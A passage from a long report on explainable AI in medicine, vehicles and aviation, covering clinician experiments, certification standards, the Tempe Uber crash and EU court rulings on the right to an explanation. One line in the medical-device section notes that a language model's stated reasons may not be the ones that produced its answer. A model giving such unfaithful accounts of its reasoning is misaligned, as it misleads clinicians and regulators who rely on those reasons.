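| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Clinicians who read the heatmap correctly could have seen that the model was relying on something irrelevant to pneumonia, but few seem to have done so.

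The heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased model by about two percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. They may have been useless, or they may have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the bias. Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm is therefore slightly too strong.

A hospital usually can't tell in advance which predictions are biased. On the average figures, a model without heatmaps would make clinicians less accurate overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about a third. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that removing bias before clinicians use a model matters much more than adding heatmaps afterwards.

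### Two ways to explain the same X-ray

The form of an explanation can affect people's decisions without their realising it. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays. After looking at each image, they received advice from a simulated AI tool that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions the advice was based on, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

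| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

Boxes worked better when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, the difference was too small to mean much. Physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice faster whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown its influence.

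Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand, to imitate a very good system. A real system's boxes might be less precise. No group received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either type was better than none.

Physicians given wrong advice reached the wrong diagnosis about three times in four, even though they had already looked at the image. People who priced apartments did better when they had to commit to an estimate before seeing the advice. If that result carries over to medicine, looking at a scan first may not be enough, and hospitals might do better to have doctors write down a diagnosis before they read the advice.

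### When explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people chose between options with and without AI. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so the average person with help would do better than about 70% of people without it. Compared with AI advice alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one would do better than about 54% of those who didn't.

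Even that small gain may be an overestimate. In the experiments with the lowest risk of bias in their design or reporting, it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a trial with the same pattern, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and only to 88.5% when saliency maps were added.

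Some explanations have helped considerably more. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those given explanations with the AI's advice had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those given the advice alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased images caught and the share of healthy images cleared. Both groups caught 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that explanations raised the share of healthy images cleared from about 68% to 77%.

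One likely reason for this success is that a radiologist can check for a lesion by looking. If an explanation points to a spot where she sees only normal tissue, she can dismiss it. In the experiment with the biased models, no one could tell from a single spot on an X-ray why a patient's breathing had failed, because the diagnosis also depended on the patient's history and laboratory results.

TNM staging describes how far a cancer has spread. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports that radiologists caught errors when they could compare an explanation with individual lesions on the scan, but that type of explanation didn't show how the system had got from the lesions to a stage. Radiologists most trusted the type closest to their own reasoning, but it took more mental effort.

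Explanations also need to give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people recognise deceptive writing, which is hard to do unaided. They did little for people judging whether a product review was positive, probably because people can tell that by reading it. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

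Whether explanations help also depends on the user's expertise, but not in a simple way. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations helped doctors who were not X-ray specialists but did not significantly help specialists. In the experiment with boxes, the explanations helped radiologists only when the tool reported low confidence in correct advice, and other physicians only when it reported high confidence. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experienced clinicians tend to trust AI less, which is reasonable since they need it less. Yet individual clinicians often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they sometimes made people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

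A trial can hide this danger if all its advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its participants saw only correct advice. Someone who accepted all of it without thinking would get a perfect score, so an explanation that merely made people more compliant would look like a success.

### Seconds to decide

Checking an explanation takes time. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that understanding a model requires some clinicians to commit substantial time. In the X-ray experiment, physicians spent about 19 seconds on the advice even with the quicker type of explanation, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than 500 metres in that time.

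A safety driver, who supervises a self-driving car during tests, may have a second or two to react. If the car shows her why it classified a shape as a shadow, she has to judge whether the reason is good, estimate how likely the car is to be wrong, and decide what to do. A confidence signal removes the first step and much of the second. She may lose little without the reasons, because explanations often add little to a confidence score even when there is no time pressure. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve people's performance beyond what they achieved with the model's confidence scores.

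A confidence signal has to be calibrated, so that the system is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A model can also be wrong when its reported confidence is high, like the one that predicted pneumonia for patients over 80. The Royal Society lists confidence estimates among proposals to help people in the justice system interpret risk scores. Drivers have less time than judges to interpret such an estimate, so they need something closer to an alarm.

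Alarms are hard to design when failures are rare. Suppose a car fails to recognise one cyclist in 10,000, and its alarm sounds in 99% of those failures but also in 1% of encounters when nothing is wrong. For every 10,000 cyclists, the driver will hear roughly one real alarm and 100 false ones. Hitting a cyclist is surely more than 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, so she should still react every time, but after dozens of false alarms she may well stop reacting.

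Reporting the system's state avoids some of this guesswork. A message such as "camera blocked" or "automatic steering off" is either true or false, and the driver can tell from it what she must now do herself. The car can also report a blocked camera minutes before she meets a cyclist, while she still has time to slow down. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects needs to know immediately that she is flying the aircraft, but the reason can often wait until she has it under control.

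These messages can cover only what the system detects. Beaudouin and colleagues wanted the driver to know that her car had not recognised a cyclist, but if none of the car's sensors picked up the cyclist, the car cannot report the failure. At best, it can warn her about conditions in which it tends to miss people, such as low sun or heavy rain. Developers have to identify those conditions in testing, where detailed explanations of earlier failures may help.

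### What people want from an explanation

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is the standard account of what the social sciences can teach designers about explanation. The Royal Society's points about contrast, selection and causes come from it, as does a fourth point, that explaining is often a social exchange. *XAI-P-T* (2020) divides explaining into a cognitive process, in which a person picks out some of the causes of an event, and a social process, in which she passes that knowledge on, as in a conversation.

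Explanations that follow these habits are easier to understand, but each habit can also make a wrong output more convincing:

- *Contrast*: A doctor asks why the system suggested a stroke rather than a migraine and gets a good answer. If the patient actually has low blood sugar, the comparison gives her no reason to think of it.
- *Selection*: A stroke alert might depend on a drooping face, a weak arm and a smudge on the scan. A short explanation that mentions only the first two would sound sensible and leave out the fault.
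- *Causes*: "Low risk because she has asthma" accurately describes the faulty pneumonia model, but it sounds like a medical fact. "Asthmatics in these records died less often" is clumsier, but more likely to make a doctor ask why.
- *Social exchange*: In conversation, people usually assume that someone who gives reasons knows what they are. Users may extend the same assumption to a language model that explains itself fluently.

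People may also trust reasons that resemble their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features clinicians named in skin images with those an AI system gave as its reasons. When clinicians and the system agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians' trust rose with the overlap in their reasons, but the correlation was very weak (0.087).

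None of the experiments described here tested these four habits separately, so their effect on misplaced trust is plausible but still mostly unproven. The closest evidence comes from the experiment with boxes on X-rays. A box selects one region and takes little effort to understand, and physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice faster, even when it was wrong.

Designers could counteract this by showing the strongest evidence against an alert next to the evidence for it. A doctor would then have a reason to consider low blood sugar before treating a patient for a stroke. She would also have more to read, and might well rate the system lower because of it.

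## Explanation as evidence of safety in aircraft, vehicles and medical devices

Explanations of a stroke-alert system might be more useful to the engineers and officials who decide whether hospitals may use it than to a doctor with minutes to decide about one patient, because they have months and can run experiments on the system. This depends on whether an explanation can count as evidence that a system is safe. The rules on what counts as evidence are mostly older than machine learning, and they assume that people wrote the software.

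### From requirement to code to test

Suppose programmers write the emergency-braking system by hand. They start with a hazard, hitting an obstacle, and derive a requirement from it: the car shall brake whenever the radar and the camera both respond. One line of code does this:

if R = 1 and C = 1, then brake

For the most critical aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough here. The car should brake when both signals are on, but not when only the radar or only the camera is on.

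An auditor can trace every requirement to its code and test, and every line of code back to a requirement. If the tests never run a line, either someone forgot a requirement or the line shouldn't be there. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes this V-model as central to the certification of civil aircraft.

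Regulators want all this paperwork because testing a finished product can't show that very rare failures are rare enough. If failures happen at random at a constant rate r, then to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r, a tester needs a run without failures lasting

hours = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

For large aircraft, the usual limit on catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. Confirming this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. So regulators also look at how the developers worked, on the theory that a disciplined process leaves few mistakes.

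In many industries the developer assembles all of this in a safety case. The developer states a main claim, such as "the car brakes in time for obstacles on dry city streets", and breaks it into smaller claims that together support it: the sensors work, the code does what the requirement says, and the brakes respond fast enough. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and an assessor can challenge any part of the argument.

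A trained network makes it hard to trace a requirement through the design to the tests. Engineers can write a requirement for a network with 11,301 parameters and test the network against it, but no single parameter carries out any part of the requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two industry bodies that are writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, similarly say that the machine develops the low-level design and that nobody can trace this design directly to what the aircraft needs. Checking which code the tests run doesn't help either. An ordinary network performs nearly all of its multiplications on every input, so a single test can run nearly all the code while showing almost nothing about whether the network meets the requirement.

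*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) observes that a network's closest equivalent to source code is its training process and weights, and that the requirements specify neither. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, most networks give the same output for the same input, contrary to the paper's suggestion that they may not. But an auditor can't find a reason, traceable to a requirement, why the network should give that output.

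Even the requirement for detecting pedestrians is hard to write, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Developers turned to machine learning for this reason.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) looked for places where explanations could help fill this gap. They concluded that this depends on who is asking for the explanation and at what point in the system's life.

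As in the stroke example, developers want explanations so they can find faults, and clinicians need a local explanation when they make a decision. Before approval, a regulator needs a global explanation of the model and its training data, including, for instance, whether the data cover every kind of road junction in the country. After an accident, investigators need both local and global explanations to learn what went wrong and whether it could happen again. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during a journey would help the driver of an automated car much. They think a more powerful model may be justifiable in that case, as long as investigators can still analyse it afterwards.

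Their example of an explanation before approval comes from intensive care, where doctors have to judge when a patient on a ventilator is ready to breathe without it. The researchers trained two neural networks of different designs to predict this, using 1,839 hospital admissions, and tested them on another 231. One was 86.5% accurate and the other 87.1%, so performance gave little reason to prefer either.

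They then applied DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input. The slightly less accurate network gave almost no importance to age, gender and ethnicity, and more to things a clinician would consider, such as how deeply the patient was breathing. The other gave more importance to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance alone isn't enough to judge whether a model is suitable in a safety-critical situation.

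The example shows how an explanation can prompt a question that accuracy figures would not, but the explanation isn't enough to answer it. DeepLIFT usually gives results close to those of integrated gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues showed that integrated gradients can be a very poor guide to what happens when an input changes. A regulator who is worried about age could change the ages in the test records, run both networks again and count how many predictions change. McDermid and colleagues themselves warn that a model that doesn't appear to use gender may still be biased.

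They also point out that these methods only describe a model. A chart of feature importance can show that a network relies on breathing depth, but not that the hospital was right to use this network or that the developers chose suitable data. People made those decisions and have to justify them, and a safety case is a natural place to do that. McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations could support the safety case's claims about the choice of model and the quality of the data, and that local explanations gathered in service could later raise or lower confidence in the case.

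### What 15 experts expected

Certifiers seem less hopeful. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. Most knew about both certification and explanation methods, and the rest knew about one of the two.

Many of the interviewees had used explanation methods successfully to find errors in a model, check during development that it was behaving plausibly, or understand their data better. Other projects had failed because the intended audience couldn't follow the explanations or because domain experts had no time to look at them. SHAP was popular because it is free and easy to use, although the interviewees knew the criticisms of it and were sceptical of its reliability.

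They disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected explanations to matter very little, either because regulators can set performance thresholds instead or because the methods will never be robust enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used explanations to catch faults, thought they should be one small piece of evidence among several. AI safety researchers hold roughly the same view. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* summarises a review of 329 publications that lists explanation as one of five approaches, along with extensive testing, limiting the system to a set of safe outputs, building in fallbacks for when it fails, and checking it throughout its life.

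Almost all interviewees agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least not without user studies. This makes certification difficult, because certifiers need a threshold for deciding whether a system passes.

Two of them raised a deeper problem. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume the evidence is true. If a report says that a brake survived 100,000 cycles, they assume somebody ran the brake 100,000 times. But an explanation of a network can be false even when everyone is honest. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues think is hardly possible with current methods, or the certifier has to examine how the manufacturer produced it, which requires expertise that many certifiers don't have.

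Another interviewee said ordinary software testing relies on two assumptions. One is that a test result holds for similar inputs, so a system that works with an obstacle at 30 metres and at 40 will work at 35. The other is that competent programmers don't make completely unpredictable mistakes. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, whose output can change when a few pixels are altered.

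The fifteen participants came from the researchers' own networks and all had ties to Germany, Austria or Switzerland, so the study can't show how common these views are. But there is a good reason why a method might work for finding faults and fail for certification. When Rudin's X-ray network was found to be using the word "portable", a single explanation was enough to show that something was wrong, but even a thousand sensible-looking explanations would not have shown that the network had no faults. A developer misled by an explanation wastes time looking for a fault that isn't there, while a certifier misled by one lets a faulty product go on sale.

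### Aviation: monitors, recorders and a limit on use

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more specific than most regulators about what it wants explained. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, divides explainability by audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed information on how the model works inside, while pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can understand and use in the moment.

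The paper sets nine objectives for the first group. A company that wants approval should list who needs explanations and why they need them, and document the methods it will use. For networks that process images, the paper suggests methods such as saliency maps and local approximations, but says these suggestions are illustrative and likely to change with research. This caution is wise, given the weaknesses that tests have found in those methods.

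The other six objectives involve hardly any explanation in the usual sense. The system should report how confident it is in its output, monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within the limits for which the company has shown that it works, and store the monitoring results along with any data needed to explain its behaviour later. These requirements are easier to check than an explanation. For example, whether a landing camera is receiving darker images than any it was tested on doesn't depend on anyone's choice of baseline.

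EASA also wants companies to provide "learning assurance" before explanations. This means showing that the data are representative and that the model performs well on cases it hasn't seen. Without that confidence, according to the paper, explainability is "impractical". Learning assurance adds a second V, covering data, training and verification, to the traditional V-shaped development process, and engineers call the result a W-shaped process.

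Learning assurance is also difficult. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence of no safety gaps anywhere in the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions it is meant to work in. One suggested method is to divide that domain into boxes and check each one. If each condition is split into ten intervals, three conditions, such as altitude, speed and brightness, produce 1,000 boxes, and ten conditions produce ten billion.

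In its concept paper, EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to explain how a model works, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. It also limits where machine learning may be used. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA said it would at first accept no machine-learning component with parts at levels A or B, and would accept only level D for models trained on data without known answers. The agency will revisit these limits as it gains experience, but for now they probably protect passengers more than any of the explanation methods do.

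In November 2025, EASA proposed its first formal rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have, and that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation rules.

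EASA (2026) has released a third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be somewhere else or not present at all. An explanation in the cockpit is no use when nobody is there, so for such systems the recordings and the explanations for engineers would have to be sufficient on their own.

Companies are already trying out explanations during flight for systems with a pilot. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in a competition that EASA ran in September. It helps a crew organise information, compare options and see where they are uncertain, and its maker says the crew can trace its reasoning. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators the same month, EASA (2026) warned that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

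### Medical devices: a clinician who can check the basis

In American law, explanation can determine whether regulators review a product at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records, and give recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

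The stroke detector fails the first condition because it analyzes scans. It is therefore a device however well it explains itself, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will want evidence that it works. The Nairobi clinics' warning tool is harder to classify. A similar tool sold by an American company would analyze notes and give its reasons in a few sentences, and its classification would depend largely on whether those reasons were the basis of the warning. The reasons a language model gives for its answer may not be the ones that produced it.

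The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software recommends meeting the condition with a plain-language description of how the software reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and the results of its validation. It also recommends telling clinicians when information about a patient is missing. The FDA has also taken the view that a clinician in an emergency has no time to review this information, so software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify.

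The FDA loosened the guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The weak point is the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for the software's advice will do so, and will notice if it is wrong. In the experiments with chest X-rays, many clinicians who had both the image and an explanation still accepted bad advice. Those tools would count as devices, but there is no obvious reason to expect clinicians to check written advice more carefully. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the FDA's scrutiny if its software explains its advice, even though busy clinicians may not check it.

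For software that does count as a device, regulators ask for openness more than for explanations. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. Under these non-binding principles, manufacturers should tell users what a device is for, how they developed it and how well it performs. They should explain its logic only "when available", so they can still sell black-box devices. A hospital can still learn from the other information whether the manufacturer tested the device on patients like its own, which may well be more useful than a heatmap.

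### Road vehicles: standards and recorders

Car makers follow two older safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even though every part is working as designed, such as when a camera can't cope with low sun. Most machine learning failures are of this second kind. According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing how interpretable a model is, to show that the model bases its decisions on relevant data and not on accidental patterns, and manufacturers can make this a pass-or-fail test.

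In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, its first specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers that follow this voluntary specification must make a structured argument, in effect a safety case, that covers the AI system from the choice of data to monitoring on the road. They still have to decide which evidence will convince an assessor.

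Rules on recording are firmer but limited in scope. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a recorder that logs when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. An ordinary event data recorder stores data such as speed and braking from the last few seconds before a crash. Neither recorder has to store how the car's software classified what its sensors detected.

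The US road safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates inspectors who can investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than assign blame, as air accident investigators have long done. How much these inspectors can find out will depend on what data the manufacturer chose to save.

### The Tempe crash

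On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed her. A safety operator was sitting behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software had done. The main steps in its 2019 report were these:

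| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Nothing |
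| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Waited for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman, about 110 metres away. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was still about 50 metres from her. Firm braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 28 metres.

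Much of what happened can be explained from the logs. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to stop the car from braking for false alarms, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while their system was driving.

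All of these were human design decisions, which investigators could find by reading documents and asking engineers, without a saliency map. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

But the table doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It records the classifier's outputs, not how it arrived at them. The cause might have been the unusual shape of a person and a bicycle seen from the side, a lack of similar examples in the training data, or something nobody would think of. Anyone investigating with the methods described earlier would need the stored sensor data and the exact version of the software, and would get several answers that might conflict.

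The most important repairs didn't require an explanation of how the software classified objects. A car that keeps track of where an object has been, and brakes for anything in its path, is safer whether or not it can tell a bicycle from a van. When Uber later ran a newer version of its software on the recorded sensor data, the new version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. This counterfactual test changed the software rather than the input, and its result is stronger evidence than a feature attribution would have been.

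Still, an engineer who doesn't know why the classifier wavered can't say what else would make it waver. It might do the same with wheelchairs or pushchairs. The engineer can test those obvious cases, but an explanation might have pointed to a less obvious one.

### Validation or explanation

Some people think the search for explanations is a distraction. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without a full account of why it works. Theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong, so London would give more weight to careful trials that show whether the treatment works.

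Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion about medical AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that a doctor who sees a heatmap is likely to guess that the network used the features she would have looked for. They think current methods can't reassure anyone about an individual decision, and that hospitals should demand thorough validation instead, including on patients from other places.

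The usual reply is that tests can't cover conditions nobody foresaw. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can certify that a network is correct for every possible input. Even showing that a car is reasonably safe on average takes a lot of driving. In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. By the formula for aircraft, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Large fleets can now do it much faster, but strictly speaking the count has to restart after every significant update.

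The comparison with aspirin also favours AI models more than it seems to. The drug doesn't change between the trial and the pharmacy, and human bodies change little from year to year, but a hospital can replace its scanner over a weekend and so change the images a model receives. Validation on past records would not have caught the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. Only a trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice would have shown the danger, and it would have done so by harming patients.

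But this reply is weaker than it seems, because a local explanation, like a test, covers only one case. A thousand heatmaps leave the same gaps as a thousand tests and are harder to score. Drawing conclusions about unexamined cases requires some general knowledge of the model. *Explainable AI: Learning from the Learners* (2026) compares explanation to the structural inspection of a building, since it may reveal whether a system relies on physically meaningful features, which are more likely to hold in new conditions. The paper concedes that a perfect model, which never failed, would need no such inspection. Nobody has such a model, so the usefulness of the comparison depends on the quality of the inspection tools, which so far are poor for large networks.

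Mathematical proof can sometimes show what neither tests nor explanations can, that a system has a desired property for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. Researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove a set of ten such properties for early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had only 300 hidden units and five inputs, which were quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody can write down "a person with a bicycle" as a range of pixel values, so the method can't yet be applied to the part of the Uber car's software whose classifications kept changing.

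On the evidence so far, London and Ghassemi's side has the stronger argument about what should count as proof. If an explanation suggests that a network relies on something irrelevant, an engineer can change that thing and see what happens, and the result belongs in the safety case. If the explanation looks fine, the engineer has learned much less. The other side is right that somebody has to decide what to test, and explanations are one source of ideas, but not the only one. An engineer didn't need to see inside Uber's classifier to think of testing it with a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

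## The legal right to an explanation

Safety rules govern whether a company may sell or use a system. They do little to help someone who wants to know why a system turned her down for a loan or a job. In Europe, she would start with data protection law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. When the Royal Society published its briefing the following year, scholars still disagreed about whether the law contained a right to an explanation. The argument was about these provisions:

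- *Article 22* restricts decisions that a computer takes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.
- *Articles 13 and 14* require organisations to tell people about such decisions without being asked, and to include "meaningful information about the logic involved".
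- *Article 15* lets people request the same information.
- *Recital 71* mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals are introductory passages that help judges interpret a law, but they aren't binding.

### The dispute of 2017

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people only a "right to be informed". They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision. Before scoring an applicant, a lender can give only a general explanation, such as which data it will use and how a score affects the interest rate. Afterwards, it could also tell her which facts counted in her case and how much.

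In their view, Articles 13 to 15 required only the general explanation. The recital mentioned an explanation of the decision itself but wasn't binding. An earlier draft of the law had included a right to such an explanation, so its absence from the final articles looked deliberate.

Selbst and Powles, in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 amount to a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. The information these articles require must at least enable people to use their other rights. This is a strong point because it's hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

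The Royal Society noted that any such right would be narrow, covering only personal data and decisions with no human involvement. It thought national and European courts might have to clarify the law. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has since done so in two cases about credit scores.

### A score that counts as a decision

According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

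A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

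If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, nobody had to give OQ a useful explanation. Only the lender would have had to explain the decision, and it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Wachter and colleagues had raised the question of whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The CJEU ruled that it prohibits them in principle, even if nobody objects, unless one of the exceptions applies.

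The Court didn't define "strongly". A bank that rejects 99% of applicants with low scores clearly relies strongly on the score, but one that rejects 60% might not. The case also concerned a score that one company sent to another. If the doctors at a hospital accepted a stroke system's output almost every time, a patient could argue something similar. The hospital would reply that its doctors look at the scan themselves, and a court would have to decide whether this had made any difference to their decisions.

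### The refused phone contract

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. Despite the refusal, the information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

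An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency hadn't explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing this ruling, took the agency's side, so CK went to court again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
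- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different people get the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the answer. The court then asked the CJEU what the law required.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of the result in their case. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation is mainly meant to let the person give their point of view and contest the decision. This reading is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

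Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and easy to understand. A company can't avoid the duty by saying that its model is too complicated. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed with Chris Russell in 2017, the same year that the two of them denied that a right to an explanation existed.

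*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Court settled the dispute. The Court did settle whether the right exists, at least for decisions that a computer makes alone, but how much detail people can demand is less clear. National courts still have to decide the individual disputes, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Trade secrets

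Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

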